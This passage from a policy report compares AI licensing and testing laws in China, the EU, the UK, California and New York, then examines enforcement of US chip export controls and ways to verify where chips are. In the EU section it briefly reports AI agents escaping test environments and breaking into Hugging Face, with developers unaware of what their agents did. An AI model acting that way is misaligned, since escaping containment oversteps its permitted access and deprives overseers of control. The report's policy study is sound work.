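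Tillipman argues that CAISI should run the public side of the process, with the NSA contributing classified information about threats. CAISI already works with the developers, but it lacks the money and legal authority for this larger role. The executive order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which agencies would do the technical work and with what resources. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The examining agency would therefore need strong security as well as staff who can test models.

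Tillipman proposes that the government publish a common testing method and accredit outside testers. Companies could then get models tested without sending every one to the same agency, and the public would know what the tests were meant to show.

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model could fall below the threshold and still help someone make a biological weapon, or behave in ways its developer cannot control. CAISI and the companies can test for other dangers, but those results do not determine whether the order covers a model.

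The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would count training operations, which is easier because a developer can estimate the total before training starts. De Mooy warns that the count is only a rough screen. As methods improve, developers can achieve the same ability with less computing power, and further training can add dangerous skills without taking a model over the threshold. She also notes that risks can come from several models working together with access to tools and data. An examiner who tested each model separately could miss these risks, so she wants assessments to cover the whole system and whoever assembles and deploys it to be held accountable.

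## Licensing and testing laws in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and US states

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a government review before opening a chatbot to the public. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes stricter "release gate regulation", in which a regulator uses independent tests to decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model. China's review is a gate of this kind, but it mostly checks what a chatbot will say. Developers in the European Union don't need permission to release a model, but the EU can order a dangerous one off the market. British ministers have asked Parliament for powers to look into AI incidents. Laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

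| Regime | First proposed | Adopted | First enforceable | First known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: interim measures on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Local warnings and shutdowns in 2024 |
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2026 (duties from 2 August 2025) | Binding information requests, 29 August 2026; no fine |
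| UK: AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 19 October 2026 (bill announced July 2024) | Not yet law in early December 2026 | No date | None |
| California: SB 53 | January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | No penalty known |
| New York: RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |

The Chinese measures took effect 126 days after the first draft. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote them with six other agencies under existing laws, so the national legislature did not have to vote. In this respect they resemble a BIS rule more than the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the governments of the member states had to approve. The Act took more than five years to become enforceable against developers of general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models, and lawmakers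 added one during negotiations.

### How China files and tests a chatbot

The interim measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include nearly every public chatbot, need a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. The measures do not apply to a company that uses a model only for research or internal work, however capable the model is.

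A developer applies to the CAC's office in its province with a safety report, its rules for labelling training data, the list of keywords it blocks and the questions it used for testing. It also gives officials access to the service so they can test it themselves. If the provincial office is satisfied, it sends the file to the CAC in Beijing for another review. The CAC then adds the service to a public list. A product built on a model that has already completed this process can usually go through a simpler local registration instead.

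China's cybersecurity standards committee published the pass marks in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard with the same main tests, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Eight concern national security and "core socialist values", and nine concern discrimination. The rest include commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable.

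The standard also tests whether the service refuses the right questions. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture. Testers draw at least 300 from each set. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

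Reviewers also read at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, and at least 96% of them must be free of illegal or harmful content.

The developer can run these tests itself or hire a testing company, but officials then ask unpublished questions of their own. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that a CAC team had come to the company's office to test its model. The company failed without getting a clear reason, asked its peers what they had done, and passed on the second attempt, in a process that took months. The measures set no deadline for the CAC to decide, so a Chinese developer can face the same open-ended wait as an American chip exporter.

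The CAC cleared its first services, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Its list had 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Many of them are narrow products, so the total is a poor measure of how many advanced models China has. Because the CAC doesn't publish the number of applications it rejects, outsiders can't tell how strict the review is.

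A company that skips the filing risks a warning and an order to shut down its service. In 2024, local officials in Chongqing issued both to a company that had offered the public access to ChatGPT without an assessment. The CAC began a wider campaign in April 2025 and reported in June that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke its rules. Its targets included missing filings and products for uses such as faking nude images. The measures also let the CAC have foreign services blocked, which gives it a way to enforce them against a developer with no staff or assets in China.

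A 90% pass mark is tolerable if the worst result is an offensive or politically unwelcome answer. It would be nearly useless for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a person who gets a dangerous answer one time in ten can keep asking. The 2024 document included advice to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but no test for these abilities. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, has more on weapons and loss of human control, but it is guidance, and a developer doesn't need to pass a dangerous-capability test to get a chatbot on the list.

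### The European Union's duties and new powers

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, give information to authorities and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of models with systemic risk must also test the model by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer from these duties.

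The European Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, a year after these duties began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Many developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had meanwhile signed a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta did not sign, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still meet their duties under the Act.

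The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself and fine developers. The Act caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Such an order would affect a model in Europe roughly as the Commerce Department's June letter affected Fable 5, and it would cover European users as well as foreign ones. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models without relying on what developers tell it.

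The European Commission first used its new investigatory powers on 29 August, 27 days after getting them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding information requests. In one, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

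Arab48 reports that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about safety and security. Mondaq's more detailed account links that number to questions about copyright and training data. If Mondaq is right, nobody outside the Commission knows how many developers had to answer questions about safety.

On 6 November, almost four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission, which had learned of some incidents from the press, wanted to know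 how many there had been and which had happened in Europe.

Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This seriously weakens any duty to report incidents, because a developer cannot report a break-in it hasn't noticed. The AI Office has opened other channels that might help. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a tool for whistleblowers and a way for companies that build on a model to report its developer. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts.

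The Commission has not announced a fine under the general-purpose rules. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. Three or four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence that the Act can't be enforced. But before August, researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

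A fine on an American developer would also become a trade dispute. When the EU announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different digital law, President Trump accused it of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The United States has already suspended one of its own export rules in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths. European officials could face similar pressure to be lenient with OpenAI or Anthropic, although the Google case suggests they don't always give in.

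### Britain's clause and the powers it leaves out

The British government has put its first AI powers into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it announced in July 2024 and introduced on 12 November 2025. The bill originally extended existing security rules to data centres, IT providers and critical suppliers (Hunton, *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament*, 2025). By September 2026 it was in its final stages in the House of Lords (Mondaq, *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*).

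*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In mid-October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

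The UK government tabled its AI clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and an industry consultation will have to follow, so passing the bill won't settle what developers have to do.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. She argues that if an energy company uses a foreign model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power. He says the government can gather information when an incident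 results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that companies report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When an MP pressed the minister to name an incident that would qualify, the minister replied that he might need to answer by letter.

Both writers are arguing for a position. Smith objects to how little scrutiny the clause received after being added so late, and Miller's company works on securing AI agents. But even on Smith's reading, the clause gives ministers a way to inspect models and penalise developers, and she does not describe any requirement that models be approved before release. The bill was still not law at the start of December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming".

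Two parliamentary committees have asked for much more. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September, pointed out that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block those that pose unacceptable risks. *Guardrails for Growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November, found the same gaps. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the ten weaknesses the Commons committee identified, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to halt unsafe development or deployment.

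Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. This did not reassure MPs, because companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Some models can't be recalled once people have copied them widely, which is a good reason to prefer a check before release to a recall power like the EU's.

The committee recommends an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training and tests, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service. The Institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept. Keeping these jobs apart might help the Institute stay on good terms with developers, who now give it access voluntarily,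 but the regulator would at first depend on the Institute's expertise.

A power to pause training would go far beyond the October clause, but it would have little effect on developers that train their models in the United States. Smith notes that Britain has no domestic developer of general-purpose models. For most frontier models, a British regulator's leverage would therefore be mainly over sales and use in Britain.

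Prime Minister Andy Burnham has not committed to the committee's bill. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement published by 10 Downing Street, he called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. He plans to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 next year. Meanwhile, he has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with testing.

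### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. They must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

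California also requires large developers to send it summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. The White House framework deals with models shortly before release, so California may learn about some dangers that a federal review would miss. But the state relies on the developer's own assessment and has no examiners inside the company.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power, these sums matter less than bad publicity and the chance of a broken promise being used against it in a lawsuit.

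Both states considered stricter laws. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it agreed to drop the ban in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar ban, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such ban.

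These state laws could still lose their force before anyone tests them in court. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could override them with a federal statute. Still, Virkkunen said in November that several states were already investigating this year's incidents.

### Why legislation is slower, and what it gains

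Comparing the AI Act's five years with the one day it took to shut down Fable 5 exaggerates the difference in speed, because the shutdown relied on existing law. BIS could write to Anthropic so quickly because Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 and the regulations already contained the clause on is-informed letters. Those rules were written for other purposes, which is why the letter fitted an AI model so badly. Now that the Commission has its powers, the relevant comparison is how quickly it can act on a new danger. It took 27 days to send its first questions and has yet to restrict a model, so nobody knows how fast it could do so in an emergency.

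Much of the delay before such laws apply comes from bargaining over the text and from grace periods. Bargaining helps lawmakers learn how a rule would affect companies they hadn't considered, but developers can use it to remove the parts they dislike most. A grace period gives companies time to comply and the regulator time to hire people, but it also gives opponents time to seek another delay. EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from those for general-purpose models, until 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

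In return, a developer can read its duties in advance. A company covered by SB 53 knows what it has to publish and when it must report, whereas Anthropic had no published rule on what kind of bypass could lead to the loss of its foreign users. Published law can still leave developers unsure whether they comply. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't give a number for how much risk is too much. China's standard has exact pass marks, but the Hangzhou company still couldn't tell why it had failed.

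Companies can also challenge decisions more easily in the EU and California. A developer can challenge a Commission fine in the EU's Court of Justice, and in California the attorney general has to persuade a court before a company pays anything. A developer forced to withdraw a model might still wait years for a judgment, but it would at least have a published decision to challenge.

Legislation also covers competitors on the same terms, whereas BIS letters can reach them at different times. Cadence received a letter about chip-design software six days before Synopsys did. The AI Act applies to every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and Arab48's report that Chinese companies received information requests shows that the Commission is prepared to apply it to them. An American export order on a model does not restrict a Chinese developer that trained its own.

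A developer can avoid these duties by keeping its model out of the market. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Britain had no AI statute, so the British delays probably have other causes, such as data-protection law or a company's commercial priorities. The AI Act may explain some of the four-percentage-point gap between the EU and the UK. Delaying a model that is good at finding software flaws also leaves European companies less secure, because they have to wait for a tool that attackers elsewhere may already be using.

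## Detecting and punishing violations of the chip controls

Large chip companies such as Nvidia generally obey when BIS tells them to stop selling to China. Most of the people charged with breaking the chip controls work further down the supply chain. They buy servers for a supposed customer in a permitted country, then send them on to China. The three largest cases the Justice Department has announced since late 2025 involve goods worth almost $1 billion by its figures, and most of the goods had left before investigators arrested anyone. Much of what follows is still allegation, since only some of the defendants have pleaded guilty.

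### How investigators come to suspect a sale

Nvidia sells some chips directly to customers, but many go first to server builders, such as Super Micro and Dell, and then through distributors and resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few major distributors supplying a scattered network of smaller resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips. But a warning sign, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs, obliges the seller to ask questions, and a seller that tells its staff to avoid the subject can't then claim it didn't know.

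Foreign resellers are liable too, because American jurisdiction over a chip continues after it leaves the country. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but the Justice Department has to gain custody of a foreign suspect before it can put him on trial.

Sellers' checks on their customers stop some buyers. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an alleged plot, starting in mid-2023, to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the group had failed its checks and got no chips from Nvidia. But prosecutors say the group was trying to buy from a California hardware company. A buyer whom Nvidia turns away can still try a server builder or reseller with looser checks.

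BIS can also check customs filings, in which exporters must declare the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves the United States. But a filing contains only what the exporter declares. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles, ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, for which no licence was needed at the time. Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, an associate of Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. If so, the Malaysian government had better evidence of where the servers went than US customs records did.

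EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* notes that since November 2026 a shipment like this to Malaysia has needed a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. BIS can therefore question the buyer before the servers leave. A buyer willing to lie on a packing list can also lie on a licence application, but it now has to lie in answer to officials' questions.

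Investigators also depend on tips and on companies that report themselves, which companies do partly because BIS can reduce the penalty if they do. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC inside. TSMC then told the Commerce Department about the chip. US customs filings could not have revealed this, because TSMC had made the chip in Taiwan for what looked like an ordinary Chinese chip design company.

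BIS also conducts end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to see whether goods are where they should be. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with diverting its servers through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspection where the Southeast Asian company was supposedly storing the real servers. Super Micro's own compliance team audited one warehouse in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers there, according to EconoTimes.

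Some of the same replicas appeared again that December, when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect. A broker named Willy Sun had helped put serial-number stickers on them, and during the visit he allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun later pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. The inspection came too late to keep the real servers out of China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth had gone there between late April and mid-May, seven months earlier.

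### BIS's staff and budget

BIS has about 430 employees after recent staff losses. They handle licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every product it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2025 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. One of them covered both Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that included most of the transit countries in the AI-server cases.

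These numbers understate the effort somewhat, because the FBI and Homeland Security also investigate smuggling and the Justice Department prosecutes it. BIS agents worked with at least one of these agencies in the Super Micro and Houston cases. Those agencies have many more agents than BIS but also many other crimes to pursue.

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap, which they also blame on BIS's outdated technology. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, more than ten times BIS's 2026 budget.

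### How many chips reach China

The court cases give a rough minimum. The Justice Department's figures are at least $510 million for those few weeks in the Super Micro case, more than $300 million for Earthmade, and at least $160 million for a Houston investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, for a total of about $970 million. Earthmade's 27 servers cost $7.6 million, and such servers usually hold eight chips, so each H100 cost about $35,000. At that price, $970 million would buy about 28,000 chips.

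This estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the servers contained older, cheaper A100s and others contained newer, more expensive chips, and the Gatekeeper figure includes attempted exports. If everything the Southeast Asian company bought reached China, the three cases would amount to about 84,000 chips. Court cases also leave out schemes that investigators have missed or are still investigating.

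In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. They relied mainly on press reports and other public evidence, and arrived at a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no public sales figures for smuggled chips, and journalists may report the same operation twice or miss a large one. At Earthmade's price, 140,000 chips would be worth about $4.9 billion.

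From sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, the Financial Times estimated in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. The Super Micro indictment, released eight months later, alleges that a single scheme moved half that amount in about three weeks. So the newspaper's minimum looks believable, and the true figure may have been much higher.

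Nvidia's sales by country don't help much in counting smuggled chips. In its 2025 financial year, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for about 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%, because companies routinely use the city to handle invoices for equipment that goes elsewhere. None of these estimates includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

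### The main cases and how long they took

| Case | Value | Conduct | Outcome so far | Delay after the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence: chip-design tools for a Chinese military university | About $45 million | 2015–2021 | July 2025: agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million | About 4 years |
| Applied Materials: chipmaking machines for SMIC | About $126 million | 2021–2022 | February 2026: settled for about $252 million | More than 3 years |
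| TSMC-made chips found at Huawei | Not public | Discovered in 2024 | No penalty known | Unresolved |
| Operation Gatekeeper: H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million, including attempts | October 2024–May 2025 | October 2025: two guilty pleas | About 5 months |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted in spring 2025 | From about October 2023 | March 2026: three men charged; one later pleaded guilty | About 10 months from the spring 2025 shipments to the charges |
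| Earthmade: A100 and H100 servers | More than $300 million | 2023–2024 | October 2026: owner arrested | At least 21 months |

The two corporate settlements took longest. Cadence sold chip-design tools, partly under an alias, to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. Applied Materials sent machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and the subsidiary shipped them to SMIC without the licence that the Entity List required. Both companies stayed in business and could pay penalties, so investigators had less reason to hurry than with a smuggler who might disappear.

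Operation Gatekeeper moved much faster. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Houston businessman, Alan Hsu, and his company falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to fund the scheme. They pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. The government also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, so it stopped part of the trade as well as punishing it. Prosecutors allege that workers for another defendant replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company. The Wire China reports that this defendant and a fourth have pleaded not guilty.

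The Justice Department announced Gatekeeper in December 2025, on the same day that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s. Selling them to China without a licence was still a crime, but prosecutors will find it harder to persuade a jury that a chip threatens national security when the government has begun to approve its sale.

The Earthmade case was slower. CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers* dates the conduct to 2023 and 2024, while the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced Lui's arrest on 1 October 2026. By then, a server that left in 2023 could have run for most of its useful life. Prosecution can deter other sellers, but it rarely recovers chips that have reached a Chinese data centre.

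Even after an arrest, a case can take years to resolve, and its outcome is uncertain. Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, almost four years after the scheme allegedly began. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and the third defendant remains at large in Taiwan. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. In one of the five smuggling cases that EconoTimes reviewed, a judge excluded key evidence.

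Many cases are much smaller than these. In November 2025, authorities arrested four people in Florida, Alabama and California. The Department of Justice accuses them of using fake contracts and false paperwork (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025). The defendants had received about $3.8 million from China, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Small schemes can take as long to investigate as large ones, because investigators still have to trace the money and prove what the sellers knew.

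The TSMC case is hard to compare with these because the controlled goods came straight from a factory. Officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of the silicon dies used in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, after another Chinese company, Sophgo, ordered matching chips. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Each die was much less powerful than an H100, and Huawei still had to find memory and package the processors. Even so, this failure of customer checks may have given China more computing power than the smuggled servers in all the court cases. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

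### Penalties and the chance of being caught

ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation. Prosecutors usually add other charges, such as smuggling, which carries up to 10 years. Lui's charges carry a combined maximum of 50 years.

BIS can also impose a civil penalty without proving that the seller meant to break the law. The maximum for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can bar an offender from dealing in American exports altogether, which would hurt a server company more than most fines. If BIS thinks a violation is imminent, it can impose such a ban for up to 180 days without waiting for a hearing, and can renew it.

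Sentences can be far below the maximum. A California court gave one defendant a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). This case is weak evidence of the average sentence, because judges consider the size of the scheme and the defendant's part in it.

Whether a fine deters a seller depends on how likely the seller thinks the fine is. Suppose a company can make an illegal sale for $10 million with a 50% profit margin, and the only punishment is a fine of twice the sale's value. The company would gain $5 million and risk a $20 million fine. The expected fine is $20 million multiplied by the chance of being caught, so it exceeds the profit only if that chance is above 25%. With a 10% margin, a chance above 5% would be enough.

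A fine deters less when it comes long after the sale. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, a $20 million fine paid five years later is equivalent to about $12.4 million on the day of the sale. The chance of being caught then has to exceed 40% to deter the sale.

Applied Materials was in roughly this position. Its gross profit margin is a little under 50%, its fine was twice the value of the machines, and BIS took more than three years to reach a settlement. The fine was still less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. But a company like this also fears losing its export privileges, and its managers fear prosecution, so the 25% figure probably overstates the chance of detection needed to deter it.

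A larger fine has no added effect on a shell company that has no money left by the time it is fined. Only seizing the goods, or imprisoning owners whom a court can reach, will have much effect.

We can't tell from the evidence whether the real chance of being caught is above or below 25%. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, the roughly 28,000 in the three largest cases, which span 2023 to 2025, would be less than 20% of the total for those years. But if the true number for 2024 was near the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range, investigators have caught a large share.

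### Checking on chips after their sale

BIS can add up past shipments from licence applications and export filings, but these records don't show how many chips are in a building today. Ordinary exporters don't have to keep inventories of where their chips are. BIS requires data centres with its special "validated end user" approval to keep such inventories and report on them twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten checks that they think BIS, exporters or outside auditors could have working within about a year. The table lists seven of them.

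| Check | How it works | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Auditors follow a sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data centre | Low | Sellers can forge documents |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers and equipment with the records | High | Expensive; staff can stage fake equipment |
| Remote video | Fixed cameras, or staff with a camera, show the chips to an auditor | Medium | Staging and AI-generated video |
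| Random return requests | The owner must send in a chip chosen by serial number | High | Needs a chip registry and secure storage |
| Location by signal delay | A trusted server times the chip's reply | High | Works only while the chip is connected |
| Deeper customer checks | Sellers trace a buyer's owners and supply chain | Medium | Screens buyers before a sale, not afterwards |
| Audits of cloud providers | Auditors examine how much computing each customer received | Medium | Needs access to the provider's records |

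The Super Micro case shows why an inspector must do more than count boxes. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the identities of the people they meet, test that machines work, and look for altered labels. A better check is to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with its built-in secret cryptographic key, which a replica could not do. Checking thousands of chips this way would take a long time, so inspectors would have to choose a sample.

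Return requests would let BIS check a sample of chips without sending inspectors abroad. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country first. Suppose a data centre has secretly sent a tenth of its chips to China. If BIS asks for 20 chips at random, the chance that all 20 are still there is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, so BIS would detect the diversion about 88% of the time.

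Data centres already remove chips that fail. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100 and H100 chips each year. A few more removals would therefore be a small burden, especially if BIS supplied temporary replacements. The burden on the embassies would be greater, because they would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

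With so few officers, BIS would need help to run any of these checks on a large scale. Avellar and Grunewald propose accredited private auditors, but BIS has no accreditation system yet. An auditor paid by the data centre would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would have to repeat some audits itself and remove auditors who missed problems.

A more basic limit is that inspectors can check only the sites they know about. In Iraq in the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. A chip inspector who visits a registered data centre will likewise find nothing wrong if the smugglers bought their chips under another company's name. BIS would still need customs data, tips and financial records to know where to look.

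### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location checks rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A landmark server in a known place sends a challenge to a chip, and the chip signs its answer with its secret key. The server measures how long the answer takes to come back.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. In 10 milliseconds a signal can therefore cover 2,000 kilometres, which is enough to reach a chip 1,000 kilometres away and return:

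maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

If a landmark server, meaning one whose location is known, gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. An answer that fast to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 kilometres away. It wouldn't rule out China if the server were in Bangkok, since southern Yunnan is only about 800 kilometres from there. An answer in 5 milliseconds would, because it would put the chip within 500 kilometres of Bangkok. Officials would therefore want many landmark servers near the countries they worry about most.

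A smuggler can delay the chip's reply, for instance by sending it on a roundabout route, which makes the chip look farther away and leaves the result inconclusive. He can't make the signal travel faster than light, but if the system assumes ordinary network delays, he can use an unusually direct connection to make the chip look closer than it is. Someone who took control of a landmark server could also falsify its measurements.

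The bigger weakness is that a chip may not respond at all. Chips can't respond while they are in a warehouse or on a ship, and a smuggler can keep them off the outside network after they arrive. BIS would therefore have to treat a long lack of response as a reason to investigate, which would require a registry of the chips that should be responding. Many unresponsive chips would turn out to be broken or in storage.

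Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Even $12.5 million is less than the price of 50 of the servers Earthmade bought.

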